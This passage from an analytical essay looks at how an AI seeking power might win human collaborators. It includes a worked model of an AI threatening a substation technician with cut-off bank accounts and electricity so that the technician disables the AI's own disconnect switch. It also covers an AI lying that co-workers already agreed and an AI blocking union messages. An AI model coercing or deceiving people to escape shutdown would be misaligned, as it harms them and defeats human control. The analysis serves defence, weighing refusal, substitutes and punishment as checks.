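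Human officials can refuse orders, and Davidson and colleagues consider this an important check on rulers. Their examples include the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order, but the next official in line did so. Refusal depends on people recognising that an order is wrong, and it may not stop the order if only a few of them do. An official told to carry out an audit that looks like thousands of others would have little reason to refuse.

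An AI may only need most people to stand aside. Only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to a study that Davidson and colleagues cite. Coups often succeed by appearing inevitable, because soldiers do not want to resist alone. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues invent, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks the system, uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support, and then seizes government buildings without serious opposition.

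An unarmed AI could give the same false advice, but it would need officers who wanted to seize the buildings. The scenario is therefore better evidence that an AI could help one armed faction defeat another than that an AI could rule without an armed faction.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how long institutions can enforce a computer's mistakes. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, largely on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions and insisted that the software was reliable. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could have caused the apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

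Horizon had no goals, and many of its victims disputed its figures from the start. An AI that chose its targets and wrote persuasive explanations might be harder to expose. But lawyers and journalists would eventually notice if everyone who criticised it was arrested for fraud, so it would also have to avoid such an obvious pattern.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that even basic state functions, such as keeping order and collecting taxes, depend on widespread voluntary compliance. An AI that worked through the state would benefit from this compliance, but would lose much of that benefit if people learned that the AI was choosing the targets. For military AI, Davidson and colleagues recommend using several independent suppliers. Police and courts could similarly have a different system, or a person with enough time, check each important decision.

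These officials would be collaborating without knowing it, so their help would not show that anyone wanted to help an AI. This route would work best while nobody knew they had a choice about whether to help.

### A technician decides

A made-up example shows how the considerations fit together for someone who does know. An AI asks a technician at a substation to disable a switch that its owners could use to disconnect it. If the technician refuses, the AI will probably cut off the technician's bank account and electricity. In this simple model, the technician helps if

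B + d × L × (1 − s) > q × P + M

The left side covers what the technician gains by helping. B is the reward, d is the chance that refusing leads to a cut-off, L is the loss from being cut off completely, and s is the share of that loss that substitutes such as cash or a generator would offset. The right side covers the drawbacks of helping. q is the chance that the state punishes the technician, P is the penalty, and M is the moral discomfort of helping.

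Suppose B is 10, d is 0.9, L is 100, P is 200 and M is 10, all except d in the same arbitrary units. With few substitutes (s = 0.2), the left side is 10 + 0.9 × 100 × 0.8, or 82. The table compares this with a case where substitutes replace most of the loss.

| Share replaced by substitutes (s) | Chance of punishment (q) | Left side | Right side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 82 | 110 | Refuses |
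| 0.2 | 0.2 | 82 | 50 | Helps |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 28 | 110 | Refuses |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 28 | 50 | Refuses |

With few substitutes, the technician refuses to help the AI only if the chance of punishment is at least 36 percent, but good substitutes lower that threshold to 9 percent. A government that couldn't catch many helpers might therefore do better to hand out cash and generators than to hire more detectives. This conclusion depends on the invented numbers, but substitutes would clearly lower the threshold with other numbers too, because each one reduces what the AI can threaten.

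If the AI offered only the reward, without threatening a cut-off, the left side would be 10, which equals the moral cost, so the technician would refuse even with no chance of punishment. A larger bribe could change that. Some people may need no bribe, because they think AIs deserve power or rights. Karnofsky says he often hears the objection that an AI victory might be fine or even good. For someone who believes this, M could be negative.

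An AI with payment records could look for people in debt, so it might find willing helpers even if most people refused. But each approach would risk a report to the police. If one person in 100 accepted and one in 20 of the others reported it, 100 approaches would produce one helper and about five reports. The AI could reduce that risk by hiding its identity, as the recruiters who posed as Ukrainian soldiers did.

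### Promises and threats

The formula assumes that the AI will not cut off a technician who helps. If the technician sees a 50 percent chance of being cut off despite helping, then helping lowers the risk only from 90 to 50 percent. With few substitutes, the left side falls from 82 to 42 (10 + 0.4 × 100 × 0.8), and the technician refuses even when the chance of punishment is 20 percent.

Promises of rewards after a takeover are worth even less. Suppose the AI offers a technician a future reward worth 1,000 units. If the technician thinks the AI has a 10 percent chance of winning, and a 10 percent chance of keeping its word if it wins, the offer is worth only 10 units.

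An AI could solve part of this problem by paying in advance. It could also build a reputation for keeping promises by quickly and visibly restoring service to everyone who obeyed. It would have a reason to keep its promises while it still needed new helpers, but its helpers could not be sure how long that need would last.

RentAHuman offers another solution for ordinary jobs. It holds payments in escrow, so workers don't have to trust the AI agent to pay them after they finish. But people run the company, and a court could order it to freeze the money. Escrow makes an AI's promise to pay believable partly because the AI doesn't control the account, so an AI that had taken over the payment system could not offer the same guarantee.

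### When a whole crew refuses

The technician's decision also depends on what colleagues do. An AI can cut off one member of a crew of 40 as a warning to the others, but if all 40 refuse, cutting them all off would leave no one to run the substation. Suppose each member's chance of being cut off therefore falls to 10 percent. With few substitutes, the left side of the formula is then 18, and the technician refuses even if the chance of punishment is 20 percent.

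Technicians who expect the rest of their crew to help the AI may help too. The police may be unable to arrest the whole crew, so each member faces less risk, and anyone who refuses stands out. The same technician might therefore resist in one crew and collaborate in another, even if the pay and threats were the same.

Control of communications could be more useful here than control of electricity. The AI could privately tell each worker that the others had already agreed, a lie much like the false advice in the coup scenario. The lie would be hard to maintain in a crew that met every morning, but easier among people who worked alone and knew one another only by phone. The AI could also block messages from a union or the government.

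Refusal across a whole economy would be harder to organise, but also harder for the AI to punish. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of America's GDP, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and people cut off from their money can't buy much. Companies would lose customers as well as workers, and the AI would struggle to get the spare parts and fuel it needed. Its threat to cut people off is therefore most believable against a small number of people it can do without.

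Automation could remove this protection. Davidson and colleagues warn that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working if AI could replace the people involved. An AI with enough robots to replace the repair crews could cut them all off and still keep its infrastructure running. But it would also have much less use for human helpers, and might be able to use some of the robots as guards.
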